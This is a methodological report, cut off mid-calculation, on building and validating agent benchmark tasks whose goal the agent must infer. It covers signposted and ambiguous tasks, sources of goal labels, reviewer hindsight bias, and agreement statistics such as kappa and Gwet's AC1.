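# Validating and filtering agent tasks whose goal must be inferred

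## Tasks that leave the goal unstated

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools or a screen. It takes an action, such as opening a file, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it stops or runs out of steps. A computer-use agent works through ordinary software such as browsers, spreadsheets and mail programs. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks state the goal, but some score the agent on whether it works out the goal from what it can see and then reaches it.

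Researchers study such tasks because people often ask for things without saying everything they want. Someone who says "order me lunch" to an assistant who knows them expects food from a restaurant they like, at a price they would pay, without the chillies they avoid. Skill at following clear instructions is a poor guide to skill at this. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *KnowU-Bench*, a benchmark of phone tasks, that agents which excel at explicit instructions fall below 50% when the instructions are vague.

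A task with an unstated goal is easy to write badly. Because the author already knows the goal, they may not notice that the clues lead other people to a different one, or that a single clue gives it away. Benchmark makers therefore have to decide which candidate tasks to include in the final set.

### What a task consists of

*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, defines a task as a triple (*I*, *E*, *V*). *I* is the instruction in plain language, *E* is the environment (the computer, website or game in which the agent acts), and *V* is a verifier, usually a program, that decides whether the agent succeeded. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast such agents work, lists the environment's initial state as a separate part. The initial state matters a great deal when the goal is unstated, because it holds the emails, drafts and calendar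 entries from which the agent has to infer the goal.

At each step of a run, the agent receives an observation, typically a screenshot or the output of a command, and picks one or more actions, which change the environment. This repeats until the agent stops or hits its step limit, and then the checker inspects the result. Some checkers return only a pass or fail, while others add up many small tests. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop workflows, uses an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. It applies them to the final state of the machine, so the order of the agent's actions doesn't matter.

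In Yu and colleagues' definition, the verifier tests whether the outcome satisfies the objective that the instruction specifies. If the instruction omits the objective, this definition no longer identifies what to test. The checker must still contain an exact goal to score the outcome, but that goal is written only in code the agent never sees. An implicit goal is an outcome that the checker tests for but the instruction does not state.

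When a task states its goal, a reviewer can check the scoring code against the instruction, but when the goal is implicit, the reviewer has to check the code against many pieces of evidence. The reviewer also has to judge whether a sensible person would interpret that evidence as the task's author did.

### Three degrees of omission

The most extreme of these tasks give the agent no task instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of small abstract games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The agent can press a handful of keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt mentions that it is playing a game and includes the line "Your goal is to win", but no text explains what the shapes are or what ends a level. The agent has to work this out by trying actions and watching what happens, and the designers made the first level easy on purpose. They publish the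 games under four-character codes instead of their working names, which could reveal what a game is about. To make sure that people can also manage without instructions, the Foundation kept only games that volunteers from the public had finished.

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) is an office version of the same idea. It gives the agent an employee's mail, chats and files with no task attached, although the requests are written somewhere in the simulated company's workspace.

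A milder omission is the vague request with hidden intents, which leaves part of the goal unstated but seldom all of it. *π-Bench* (2026) contains 100 tasks for a personal assistant. In one, a simulated user opens by pointing to a local file of recently accepted papers and asking the agent to organise several that relate to "my research theme". The user does not name the theme or mention wanting only a small number of papers, each with a short introduction, a link to any available code, and a verdict on whether it is worth following up. These unstated requirements are the hidden intents, and the benchmark has 524 of them. Most add detail to a job the user has already outlined. The annotation rules require a clear surface goal in the opening message so that the agent can begin useful work.

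The last kind of task is made by removing the goal from a complete instruction, though the remaining text can still reveal it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a payroll task that told the agent to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates to "calculate the total earnings for each employee" and to put the result in a spreadsheet. Their shortened version names the same files and spreadsheet but leaves out the calculation. They expect a good agent to ask what it should calculate. But the shortened version still asks for a file called "april-payroll.xlsx" with columns headed "Name" and "Total Earnings", and many people would guess the calculation from that.

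### A missing goal and a missing fact

Benchmarks also leave out facts, which creates a different problem. Yuan and colleagues tag each of their 108 tasks with the kinds of difficulty it contains, and 43 (39.8%) are tagged "implicit-state inference". These tasks require information that the instruction does not state and that is "not available from a single obvious source", so the agent must look in, say, a log or a form the user submitted earlier.

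Their example is an expense reimbursement. The agent follows a PDF guide, operates an old company portal, pulls amounts out of messy receipts and matches them against email and bank records. It also needs employee details that the user didn't supply, which it finds in a previous expense report. But the goal of submitting the claim is clear throughout. The 39.8% figure is good evidence that realistic computer work often depends on information missing from the request, but it doesn't measure how many tasks have unstated goals.

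Validators need to treat a missing fact differently from a missing goal. A missing fact usually leaves a visible gap, such as an empty field on a form, and a reviewer can look up the correct entry in some record. An agent that enters the wrong employee number has understood the job but done it incorrectly. A missing goal leaves no such gap, and an agent that guesses the goal wrongly may still do a different job perfectly well. Whether that agent should fail depends on how good its guess was.

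One way to tell whether a request omits part of the goal or only a detail is to supply the missing information and see whether the description of finished work changes. Supplying an employee number doesn't change it. In an example from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), the user asks only about a software error, but a calendar entry and an earlier message together show that an experiment has to finish before a meeting. The missing information is part of the goal here, because once the agent knows about the meeting, even a good repair no longer counts as success if it comes a day too late.

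### Conditions for a usable task

If a task leaves its goal unstated, the agent should have a fair chance of finding it. *π-Bench* counts a hidden intent as recoverable if the user's opening message leaves it out but the agent has some way to discover it. The definition covers intents that are "inferred or elicited", so the evidence may be in earlier sessions, workspace files or the user's answer to a well-chosen question. Including "elicited" intents makes the standard generous, because if the agent may ask and the simulated user knows the answer, almost any intent is recoverable, even one the agent could not find by reading. For tasks in which the agent has to work out the goal by itself, a narrower definition is more useful, in which an implicit goal is recoverable if a competent person can work it out from the evidence available to the agent.

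This report uses three conditions to describe a usable task, though they are not a standard that the benchmarks share. Let *G* be the goal that the checker tests for, *u* the instruction, and *c* the context, meaning everything else the agent can inspect, including the results of its own moves in a game.

- **Unannounced:** P(*G* | *u*) is low.
- **Recoverable:** P(*G* | *u*, *c*) is high for competent people.
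- **Unordered:** no single item in *c* states *G* as an order.

P(*G* | *u*) can be read as the share of competent people who would name *G* as the goal if they saw only the instruction, and P(*G* | *u*, *c*) as the share who would name it after also going through the context. In a good task, the context might raise that share from 5% to 90%.

A signposted task, in which one obvious cue gives the goal away, breaks the "unordered" condition. An ambiguous task, in which the evidence supports two or more goals about equally well, breaks the "recoverable" one, because competent people divide among the readings and no single goal gets a high share. (A context can also be too thin to support any reading, in which case people's answers scatter. That breaks the same condition.)

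The "unordered" condition is needed because probabilities alone cannot reveal signposting. If the context raises the probability assigned to the goal from 5% to 90%, it supplies log₂(0.90/0.05), or about 4.2 bits, of information about the goal. One blunt email can supply as much information as five scattered clues. Signposted tasks also tend to produce the most agreement about the goal, so a benchmark maker who selected tasks by agreement alone would keep them.

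Deciding what counts as an order takes some judgement. A notice that incomplete claims lapse on Friday is a fact with practical consequences. An entry reading "submit Lisbon claim" on the user's to-do list is formally a note, but it works as an order if an agent could pass by obeying it and ignoring everything else. Not every benchmark excludes such orders. The quality checks in *π-Bench* look for hidden intents that leak into the opening request and for intents nobody could recover, which roughly matches the other two conditions. They allow a preference the user spelled out in an earlier session, which is sensible because the benchmark partly tests whether the agent uses what it learned before.

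### One expense claim in three versions

In an invented example, a user leaves a half-completed expense claim open on the screen. The flight and hotel are filled in, the lines for a taxi and a dinner are blank, and the status reads "draft". The user writes to the agent, "please sort this out before I'm back". The checker passes the run if the agent completes the claim for a trip to Lisbon with the right receipts and submits it. Nobody could tell from the message alone whether the user wants the claim submitted, completed so that they can sign it, or deleted because the company has already paid.

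In the signposted version, the top email in the inbox is from the user and gives instructions to add the taxi and dinner receipts to the Lisbon claim and submit it by Friday. The agent opens the email and follows them. The vague message on the screen makes no difference, except that the agent spends a few seconds finding a clear one.

The sound version has no such email. The finance department has sent all staff a notice that claims for March travel close on Friday at five. The calendar shows that the user was in Lisbon in March and is now away from the office until Monday. Two receipts in the downloads folder are dated during the trip and match the two blank lines. The portal's history shows that the user's last three claims were submitted through the assistant account the agent is now using, each within a day of the final receipt. None of these items is an instruction, and each would be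 there for ordinary reasons, but together they make one reading of the goal much better than the rest. A draft left for the user to sign would miss the deadline, and the history shows that the agent may submit the claim itself.

In the ambiguous version, a second draft, for a trip to Oslo, is open in the next tab. It is also missing two receipts, which are in the downloads folder, and it has the same deadline and a similar history. The remaining travel budget covers only one of the claims. The message now fits Lisbon and Oslo equally well, but the checker still accepts only Lisbon.

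A careful person in that position would try to reach the user, but an agent with no way to ask can only guess. If the benchmark provides a way to ask and gives credit for asking, the two-claim version instead becomes a reasonable test of whether an agent notices that it cannot know. Six of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* test roughly this, with a simulated user who answers questions.

### How each fault spoils a score

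A pass on the signposted version shows that the agent can find an instruction and follow it. Ordinary benchmarks already measure those abilities, and here they would be mislabeled as inference. *ProactBench* (2026), which grades whether an assistant offers help beyond what the user asked for, has grading rules that address the same problem in agents' replies by failing any suggestion that is "instruction-following disguised as proactivity". A grader can apply that rule to a reply, but no reply can correct a flaw in the task itself.

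Ambiguity does the opposite damage, because an agent that submits the Oslo claim gets a zero even though its choice was as reasonable as submitting the Lisbon claim. Pu and colleagues found that when information about the expected output was missing, agents produced work that was technically correct under some interpretation but did not meet the user's needs. Ambiguous tasks also make an agent look erratic, because it may choose Lisbon on one run and Oslo on the next. Worse, they favour agents whose habits match the task author's. A model that always starts with the leftmost tab could do well on such tasks without understanding them.

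The two errors do not cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 60 are sound, 20 are signposted and 20 fit two goals equally well. An agent that infers and executes perfectly will score about 90, passing the 80 sound and signposted tasks and about half of the ambiguous ones. An agent that executes perfectly but never infers anything will score 20, passing only the signposted tasks. On a clean benchmark, these two agents would score 100 and 0. The flawed tasks shrink the gap between them from 100 points to about 70, and a reader can't identify the cause from the total scores.

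Tasks with an unstated goal are harder to repair than tasks with a stated one. When Yuan and colleagues find that a checker may reject acceptable solutions, and the range of valid outputs is too wide to pin down, they tighten the instruction or remove the task. Tightening the instruction doesn't help test whether agents can find an unstated goal, because it reveals more of the goal. The task author has to add evidence to the context instead, and that evidence has to make one goal more likely than the others without making it certain. For example, adding an email that asks for the Lisbon claim would turn the two-claim version back into the signposted version.

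## Where the correct goal comes from

The correct goal has to be settled before anyone can test whether people can infer it. In the expense example, the person who wrote the task decided that Lisbon was the right claim. A larger benchmark needs a method that works for hundreds of tasks. Some benchmark makers compute the goals from the records of a simulated company, some take them from recordings of people using their own devices, and others write them into the profile of a simulated user. Each method is prone to different errors, so what validators need to check depends on the method used.

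### Goals computed from a simulated company

Chen and colleagues test their AutoBuddy agent on AutoBuddy-Bench, a set of office tasks drawn from the history of a fictional company that they generate. A language model first expands a short description of the business into a fuller profile. The generator then creates employees with dated jobs, accounts and access rights, and adds events such as finished experiments, invoices, payroll calculations and reports. It stores all of this in a temporal graph, a network of people, projects and records that a program can query as of any date. Finally, it turns the graph into mailboxes, chats, calendars and files.

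A task begins with an event that gives an employee work to do. In one example, three training runs finish at an AI lab, and an engineer has to choose which to promote. A lab rule allows comparisons only between runs that used the same training data. Run B has the lowest error but used more data, so the correct choice is Run A, the best of the comparable runs. Code computes this answer from the rule and the records, and the answer never appears in the workspace. It would be wrong only if the code had a bug or the rule was badly written.

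The workspace also contains decoys, such as requests that someone has already answered, requests addressed to a colleague, and background material. Every message, calendar entry and file record has a hidden label that the scoring program uses to recognise them. The agent lists the tasks it has found and cites the records behind each one. A listed task counts as found if it cites the right request, and as a mistake if it treats a decoy as open work. Recall is the share of the true tasks that the agent finds. Precision is the number of tasks found divided by the sum of tasks found and mistakes.

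Before any agent runs, an automatic acceptance check confirms that the generated world has enough tasks, that they cover every task type, and that each has a required output. It also confirms that each request states whatever its outcome depends on, such as the recipients or the document to update. This helps catch missing details, but it can't establish that a reader would understand the request as intended.

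Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each on a world that covers six months and has 120 tasks, spread over 44 employees and 94 workspace-days (one employee's workspace on one date). Average recall ranged from 0.50 to 0.99 and precision from 0.32 to 0.95. The agent then carries out the tasks it found, and the end-to-end score counts a missed task as zero. That score ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest recall but scored only 0.54 end to end, largely because it kept stopping to ask questions.

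The high recall figures are weaker evidence of goal inference than they look, because the mail and chat contain the requests. In one task, a colleague asks the employee which jobs in an experiment failed, and the reason and exit code for each. The colleague has stated the goal to the employee, although nobody has assigned it to the agent. This breaks the "unordered" condition, and the acceptance check strengthens the cue by requiring the request to be complete. The evaluation also narrows the agent's search to the period from the earliest event to the latest request among that day's true tasks.

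The agent still has to pick out the orders in the mailbox that are open and belong to this user, which is a real office skill but not goal inference. Some models do this badly. In 60% of the 1,663 false alarms across all runs, the agent re-opened a request that someone had already answered, and in 28% it took on a colleague's request.

Chen and colleagues report no human check of the tasks in the main text or appendices. The model results provide a little indirect evidence. For example, of the finished requests that GPT-5.6 Sol listed, it treated only 9% as open, so the workspace must usually make it clear enough that a request is finished. But one of the failures they describe shows why a human check would be worthwhile.

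An employee receives two messages from the same colleague on 9 September. In the email, the colleague asks them to send every unsent invoice with a balance of 1,500 or more, whatever its due date. In the chat message, the colleague asks them to send every overdue unsent invoice with any positive balance. These are separate tasks with separate outcomes in the simulated world, but GPT-6 Luna treated them as competing versions of one rule, asked which applied, sent nothing and scored zero on both. Chen and colleagues count the question as the model's error.

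The wording supports their reading, since neither message contains the word "only" and the employee can do both jobs without disobeying either. But an invoice for 2,000 that falls due next month satisfies the email and not the chat message, and a careful clerk might well ask before billing a customer. The problem is also fairly common. The models ended 28.9% of their attempts at business-system tasks by stopping to ask, which Chen and colleagues attribute to pairs of same-day requests like this one. If finance staff stopped to ask as often as the models do, the labels would still be correct, but it would be unfair to give the models a zero for asking.

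Labels can also become outdated during a run. In each run, Chen and colleagues excluded up to seven business-system tasks because the agent's work on another task had already changed the records from which the code computed the outcome. In Proactivity-Gym, the set of ten scenarios in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, later events depend by design on what the user and the agent did earlier. Each scenario lasts seven to ten simulated days, and some opportunities to help lapse or resolve themselves before the agent can act, so a validator has to check the label against the state the agent has reached.

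### Goals taken from what people did

Recordings of real behaviour avoid the artificiality of an invented company. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses phone logs that a manufacturer collected from 90 participants in March and April 2024. Whenever a participant switched apps, the phone prompted them to type a short description of what they were using the current app for. That description, after some tidying, became the label for the taps and screenshots up to the next switch. The dataset has 72,511 intentions across 52 apps, but only 13,149 come from people. Language models produced the other 59,362, which are used only for training.

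The same labels support two different tests. In the first, a model reads a sequence of actions and describes what the user was trying to do. The user's own words are a good standard for this test because the user knew the purpose and the actions are evidence of it. In the second, the model receives 50 earlier intentions, a summary of the user's habits and the time, and predicts what the user will do next. The best model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, predicted the correct one of about 120 intention categories 54.2% of the time. For participants whose data it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was 43.6%.

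The prediction test can mark a useful offer as wrong, because a person's next action may not be the only reasonable one. Someone who has just arranged a dinner by chat might look up the route, read the menu or go back to watching a video. If they go back to the video, the test counts an offer to look up the route as wrong, even though they might have welcomed it.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that people in exactly this situation look up the route half the time, read the menu 30% of the time and return to the video 20% of the time. The best possible predictor always answers "route", and it scores 50%. In general, the highest achievable accuracy is the average, over all situations *c*, of the probability of the most likely next action *g*:

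max accuracy = E[ max P(*g* | *c*) ]

A model at this limit has used all the information the evidence contains about the next action, but its score can still look mediocre. Yan and colleagues accept one answer per question, and their main results compare models with one another but include no human score, so a reader can't tell whether 54.2% is close to the limit or far below it. They plan to try offering several suggestions at once, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether users find the suggestions helpful.

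Ten annotators rated samples of the data for realism. Real intentions averaged 4.19 out of 5, while those that models wrote for invented users averaged 3.55. These ratings support using the synthetic data for training, but they don't answer the objection, because a realistic action can still come as a surprise.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, remove surprising actions. They began with about 20,000 records from two months of phone use by 91 people, and held back the last fifth of each person's records as possible test data. For each of these later actions, a program finds the ten most similar earlier records from the same person, averages their similarity to the action, and adds two smaller terms for how much the time and setting vary. The scores form three overlapping peaks, which Lyu and colleagues interpret as one-off actions, preferences and routines.

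Student annotators then reviewed the candidates and kept 775 preferences and 215 routines. A preference fills in details that a vague instruction omits, such as which shopping app to use. A routine is regular enough that the agent should suggest it without any instruction.

About 4,000 of the 20,000 records were eligible, and the 990 accepted tasks come from roughly a quarter of those. The filter may have missed some predictable actions, but Lyu and colleagues also found that most users mainly perform one-off actions and that some have no clear routine. Most next actions are therefore probably not recoverable goals.

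A weakness of their review is that the annotators could see the answer. The screen showed what the user did next, together with earlier records ranked by relevance to that action, and the annotator judged whether an agent could have inferred it. Hindsight makes the action seem easier to infer than it was. If a user opens a weather app, a news app and a bus timetable at eight on most mornings, each looks like the obvious routine when an annotator sees it at the top of a list of matching records. A person who had the whole history but not the answer might pick any of the three. Lyu and colleagues report no human score under those conditions.

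Lyu and colleagues also collected 100 situations that call for no suggestion. GPT-5.1 made one anyway in 62% of them, and four of the other five models in the main comparison did so in at least 94%. The models surely make suggestions too often, but the exact rates depend on how the researchers chose the situations, which they describe only as states that don't require proactive help.

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can anticipate what a user will want, but its labels are intents inferred by people rather than the user's next action. It has 100 sequences of phone and desktop screenshots, averaging about 32 images each, and pairs every sequence with three user profiles. Three people separately study a sequence and a profile and write down the intents they infer. An intent enters the answer key if at least two of them named it. The key can hold several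 intents, because a chat about a weekend meal may justify both booking a table and adding a calendar entry. It is empty for sequences of aimless browsing.

This answers much of the objection, since the label comes from what people can infer and the key has room for more than one goal. Chai and colleagues also measured how well people do on the finished benchmark. Human evaluators had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 89.7%. The final score multiplies accuracy on sequences that have intents (*F*1, which combines precision and recall) by a penalty for suggestions on sequences that have none:

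score = *F*1 × 1 / (1 + ln(1 + *n*))

Here *n* is the average number of false suggestions per empty sequence. People scored 90.35, and the best model, Seed 1.8, scored 28.05. The published penalties imply that *n* was about 0.04 for people and about 1.7 for Seed 1.8.

Human scores are high enough that unanswerable questions can't explain most of the models' failures. The human figure probably makes the benchmark look somewhat better than it is, because the key contains only goals that people had already agreed on. The key also omits any sensible intent that only one annotator thought of, so an agent that suggests it loses precision.

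Another experiment by Chai and colleagues suggests that such omissions are a minor problem. When they removed the irrelevant screenshots, GPT-5.2's precision rose from 50.5% to 92.2%. If its extra suggestions had mostly been sensible readings of the relevant screenshots, it would have kept making them. Most of them evidently came from the noise. (Some of what the annotators treated as noise might hint at real wants, of course. People do sometimes browse for shoes because they need shoes.)

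### Goals hidden in a simulated user

In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen and colleagues (not the AutoBuddy team) invent four phone users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each user's profile lists habits, written as rules that link a situation to an action, and preferences, such as a favourite delivery app. The agent sees a log of the user's past activity but never the profile. A language model wrote the log from the profile, and people reviewed it for consistency, plausibility and relevance to the tasks. Another language model, which is given the profile, plays the user and answers the agent's questions.

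The benchmark has 42 ordinary tasks, 86 personalised tasks with vague instructions, and 64 proactive tasks that specify no job. In a proactive task, the agent receives the log, the time, the place and the state of the phone, and it can act, ask for permission or stay silent. The benchmark repeats each situation for all four users, and the right response depends on their habits. At 8:10 in the morning, the grandmother usually opens her browser to check the weather in Beijing, so the agent should help with that, but it should do nothing for a user without the habit.

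Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall success rate, 60.4%. It succeeded on 84.4% of the easy proactive tasks and 53.1% of the hard ones. Of its failures on proactive tasks, 60% were unwarranted interventions and 20% were cases where it should have stepped in but didn't.

The profile makes the labels exact, but the agent gets its evidence from a log written by a model. If the model left out a habit, or mentioned it only once, the agent would still be scored as if it should know about it. Human review of the logs reduces this risk, but the reviewers can compare the log with the profile, and a habit is easy to spot when they already know it should be there.

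In one personalised task, information is deliberately missing. The user asks the agent to remove the clothes they don't like from the shopping cart. Chen and colleagues say that the logs "do not provide enough evidence" about the user's taste, so the agent should ask. The goal is recoverable under π-Bench's generous definition because the simulated user will answer, but an agent working from the logs alone could only guess.

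Asking matters a great deal, because insufficient clarification accounted for two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on personalised tasks. Without a count of how many of the 86 tasks can be settled from the logs alone, the success rate mixes the ability to infer a preference with the ability to notice that the evidence is too thin to infer one. Chen and colleagues do report a human check of the scoring, in which four experts rated 26 recorded runs and the automatic scores came fairly close to theirs. This is evidence that the scoring works, but not that the experts could have found the goals themselves.

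*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE; Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more active simulated user, who has unstated goals and works through phone apps screen by screen while the agent watches. The agent can propose a plan, which the user accepts or rejects. For example, an agent that sees a half-finished shopping list and a roommate's text about running out of soap might offer to add soap to the list. A language model drafted the 143 scenarios, and the researchers checked each one for a coherent story, realistic events and correct success criteria. The best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded about 42% of the time.

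PARE evaluates an agent's help in two ways. A simulated user decides whether a proposal serves one of its goals, and a program later checks whether the expected outcome occurred. The user accepted 78.2% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, and the model succeeded in 42.0% of scenarios. These percentages aren't directly comparable, and the agent can fail to carry out a plan that the user accepted. But some of the gap could also come from help that the user wanted and the program didn't count. Reading the runs in which the user accepted a plan but the scenario failed would show how often this happens.

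However, the simulated user already knows the goal, so its accepting a proposal is poor evidence that the goal can be inferred. The agent also receives the full text of each new message, while the user sees a shortened notification and has to open the app to read the rest, so the agent can make a good proposal before the user has any reason to want it. After 17.8% of Claude's proposals, the user ignored the offer and went to look for more information.

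Nathani and colleagues found that assistants kept the same ranking when different models played the user. This supports comparisons between assistants, but it is weaker evidence about the scenarios themselves. Gemini 3 Flash solved 64.3% of the scenarios at least once in four attempts. The remaining third may be hard, or the evidence in some of them may not lead to the expected goal, and more model runs are a slow way to find out which.

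### Correct labels that nobody could recover

A label can match all the facts that define it even when the agent can't recover the goal from what it sees. Let *w* be everything that is true in the simulated world, including the user's hidden profile. The benchmark computes the goal from the whole world, *G* = *f*(*w*), but shows the agent only a partial view, *c* = *r*(*w*). Careful engineering can make *f* correct for every task, but recoverability also depends on *r*. Worlds that look the same to the agent must nearly always have the same goal, because even a perfect reasoner can't tell which goal applies if two worlds give the same view but different goals.

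Conversely, a label can be recoverable from the evidence but wrong about the user. The three annotators in *PIRA-Bench* might all infer that a user wants to book a restaurant when the user had already decided to cook. In a test of inference, this is the less serious of the two faults, because the agent gets credit for the conclusion that the evidence supports. It would matter more in a test of whether people want the help they get.

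The shopping cart is the more damaging case. Suppose two users have identical logs and carts, each cart containing a green jacket and a grey coat. One user dislikes the jacket, the other dislikes the coat, and their profiles record this accurately. An agent that can't ask questions has no basis for treating the two users differently, so if it always removes the same item, it will fail one of them. A reviewer could check both profiles and all the scoring code without finding a mistake.

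## Expert review and agreement between raters

A reviewer can catch the fault in the shopping-cart task only by setting the profiles aside, reading what the agent can read, and judging whether the goal follows from it. Benchmark makers often give this job to a few experts with a list of rules. Some also have several people rate the same tasks and report how much the ratings agree. The conclusions either method can support depend on the question the reviewers answer and whether they already know the goal.

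### Written rules

The annotators of *π-Bench* follow separate rules for the opening request and the hidden intents. The request has to sound like the user, match the files and tools that exist, and leave out at least one requirement that matters to the task. It can't be so vague that the agent has to ask the user to restate the job. Each hidden intent has to be absent from the request, affect the work, and be specific enough for a grader to tell whether the agent dealt with it, so annotators may not write "make it better". An intent that persists across sessions also needs evidence in an earlier session or in the workspace.

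The annotators then write out a plausible way to complete the task and run it to look for missing files and unclear instructions. If the task is ambiguous or infeasible, they either remove it or revise it by rewording the request, clarifying an intent or adding material to the workspace.

The evidence rule covers only persistent intents. An intent that applies to a single session needs no evidence, because the agent can ask about it. This leaves a gap when the agent has to find the goal by itself. Requiring supporting evidence also doesn't rule out rival goals. In the expense task with two open drafts, the calendar and the receipts support submitting the Oslo claim as well as they support submitting the Lisbon claim, but a reviewer who looks only for support for the Lisbon claim would pass the task. A stricter rule would require the reviewer to name the strongest rival goal and cite the evidence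 against it.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, a set of 205 simulated phone scenarios, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) also check whether other people would share the scenario author's expectations. In one example, a user asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, and a good agent may need to let emergency contacts through. Most of the scenarios state the goal and hide a constraint on it, but a hidden goal can also depend on an author's personal expectations.

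A language model drafts each scenario and makes it harder until another model fails, a process that can easily produce tricks as well as hard problems. An author then refines the draft, and two independent experts review it. They check that the agent can discover the requirement without an arbitrary trick, that the expectation isn't peculiar to the author, and that the scoring criteria are objective. Acceptance must be unanimous, and an accepted scenario must still pass a filter based on model scores.

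Two experts are a small sample for judging what users in general expect. Suppose 70% of users would want emergency calls to get through and 30% would want silence. Two experts chosen at random from these users would both side with the majority 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so about half of scenarios this contested would pass. Experts can do better by considering what other people would want, but then the review depends on their guesses.

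### Reviewers who know the answer

Experts have to read the scoring criteria to judge whether they are objective, so they know the answer when they review a task, as the annotators in PersonalAlign did. Knowing the answer makes the goal look easier to infer than it is, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a little-known historical conflict and judged how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had learned which outcome supposedly occurred gave it a higher probability than those who hadn't, even when Fischhoff told them to answer as if they didn't know.

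A task in *π-Bench* shows how this could affect a review. The user asks for a one-week meal plan with each meal priced at 20 to 30 yuan. One hidden intent is that every meal should have a substitute, or "Plan B". The evidence for this intent comes from an earlier session about choosing gear for building muscle, in which the user preferred to have Plan B alternatives. The connection looks natural to an annotator who can see both sessions and the intent. Someone who had read only the history might conclude that the user likes alternatives when buying equipment, and not think to add substitute meals. In the two runs that the paper describes, neither DeepSeek V3.2 nor Claude Opus 4.6 offered substitutes until the simulated user asked for them. This doesn't prove that the intent can't be inferred, because a person might find something that two models missed. But an annotator who already knows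 the intent can't easily judge whether someone else could infer it.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all know the answer. Suppose one reviewer wrongly approves 30% of flawed tasks. If a second reviewer has the same error rate but makes unrelated mistakes, both will approve only 9% of them. If both make the same mistakes because they have read the goal and now see the clues pointing to it, the figure stays close to 30%. Having reviewers work separately prevents them from copying one another but doesn't remove this shared bias.

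A better procedure is for each reviewer to read the evidence, write down the goal they infer, and only then open the answer. The same reviewer can then check the scoring code. The main drawback is that each reviewer can do the blind part only once per task, so a revised task needs a new reviewer.

### Asking for the goal or for approval

Benchmark makers can ask raters an open question, "What is the goal here?", or an approval question, "Is this goal reasonable?", and the two can produce very different levels of agreement. In the expense task with two draft claims, one for Lisbon and one for Oslo, ten out of ten raters could call submitting the Lisbon claim reasonable, and another ten could say the same of the Oslo claim. If ten raters had to name the goal themselves, about five would say Lisbon and five Oslo.

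The open question estimates P(*G* | *u*, *c*), so it tests whether the goal can be recovered. The approval question can expose a goal that makes no sense, but approval shows only that the goal is one plausible goal. It is not evidence that the task is unambiguous, because every reading of an ambiguous task makes sense.

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) show how often raters disagree with the intended answer when they don't know what it is. To build test data for language models that grade customer-service agents, they told one agent in each pair of conversations to do better than the other on a criterion such as friendliness, and used that instruction as the label. Six people, in two panels of three, then chose the better conversation in 150 pairs without knowing which agent had received which instruction. The majority choice matched the label in 73.3% of pairs. In the rest, the intended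 difference was either invisible or went the other way. If the raters had been asked whether the intended conversation was friendlier, some would probably have said yes out of deference. They were comparing conversations rather than naming goals, but the lesson also applies to task authors, who know what they meant to put in.

Chai and colleagues used the open question to build the answer key for PIRA-Bench. This question takes more work because raters word their answers differently, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing before anyone can compute agreement.

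That decision can greatly change the result. Suppose ten people read the expense task. Six write some version of "submit the Lisbon claim", two write "fill in the Lisbon claim so the user can sign it", and two write "submit the Oslo claim". If these count as three different answers, 17 of the 45 pairs of readers agree (38%). If the two Lisbon answers count as the same, 29 pairs agree (64%). If all three count as "deal with the expenses", every pair agrees.

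A sensible rule is to group two answers together only if the checker would give the same verdict on both outcomes. This keeps the two Lisbon answers apart, because a draft waiting for a signature fails. An answer such as "sort out the expenses" is too vague to belong to any group and should count as a failure to name the goal. Whoever does the grouping shouldn't know the official goal, or they may read "do the March expenses" as Lisbon when the writer meant Oslo. It also helps to have two people group the answers separately and compare the results.

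Once the answers are grouped, the most useful figure is the share of raters who named the official goal, here 60%. This is different from agreement among the raters. If all ten had written "submit the Oslo claim", they would agree perfectly, but the answer key would be wrong.

### How the coefficients work

Papers more often report agreement on approval, because yes-or-no answers need no grouping. The simplest measure is raw agreement, *p*ₒ, the share of tasks to which two raters give the same label. Raters who approve almost everything will agree most of the time, even if they don't examine the tasks. An agreement coefficient is meant to correct for this by measuring how much more raters agree than they would by chance.

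Cohen's kappa does so with the formula

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept using the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything worse. Fleiss' kappa is a similar statistic for three or more raters.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

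α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all the labels and reassigned them at random. Alpha can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered scales on which some disagreements are larger than others.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels,

*p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

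where π is the average share of tasks that receive one of the labels, say "recoverable". The idea is that raters agree by luck only when they are guessing, and that lopsided answers are a sign of little guessing. Chance agreement is therefore highest, at 0.5, when the labels are evenly split, and falls towards zero as one label takes over. Kappa's version of chance agreement moves the other way and rises towards 1.

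The difference is easy to see in an example. Two raters judge 100 tasks. Both call 90 of them recoverable. On five tasks, only the first rater says "recoverable", and on another five only the second does. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater has used "recoverable" 95 times, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

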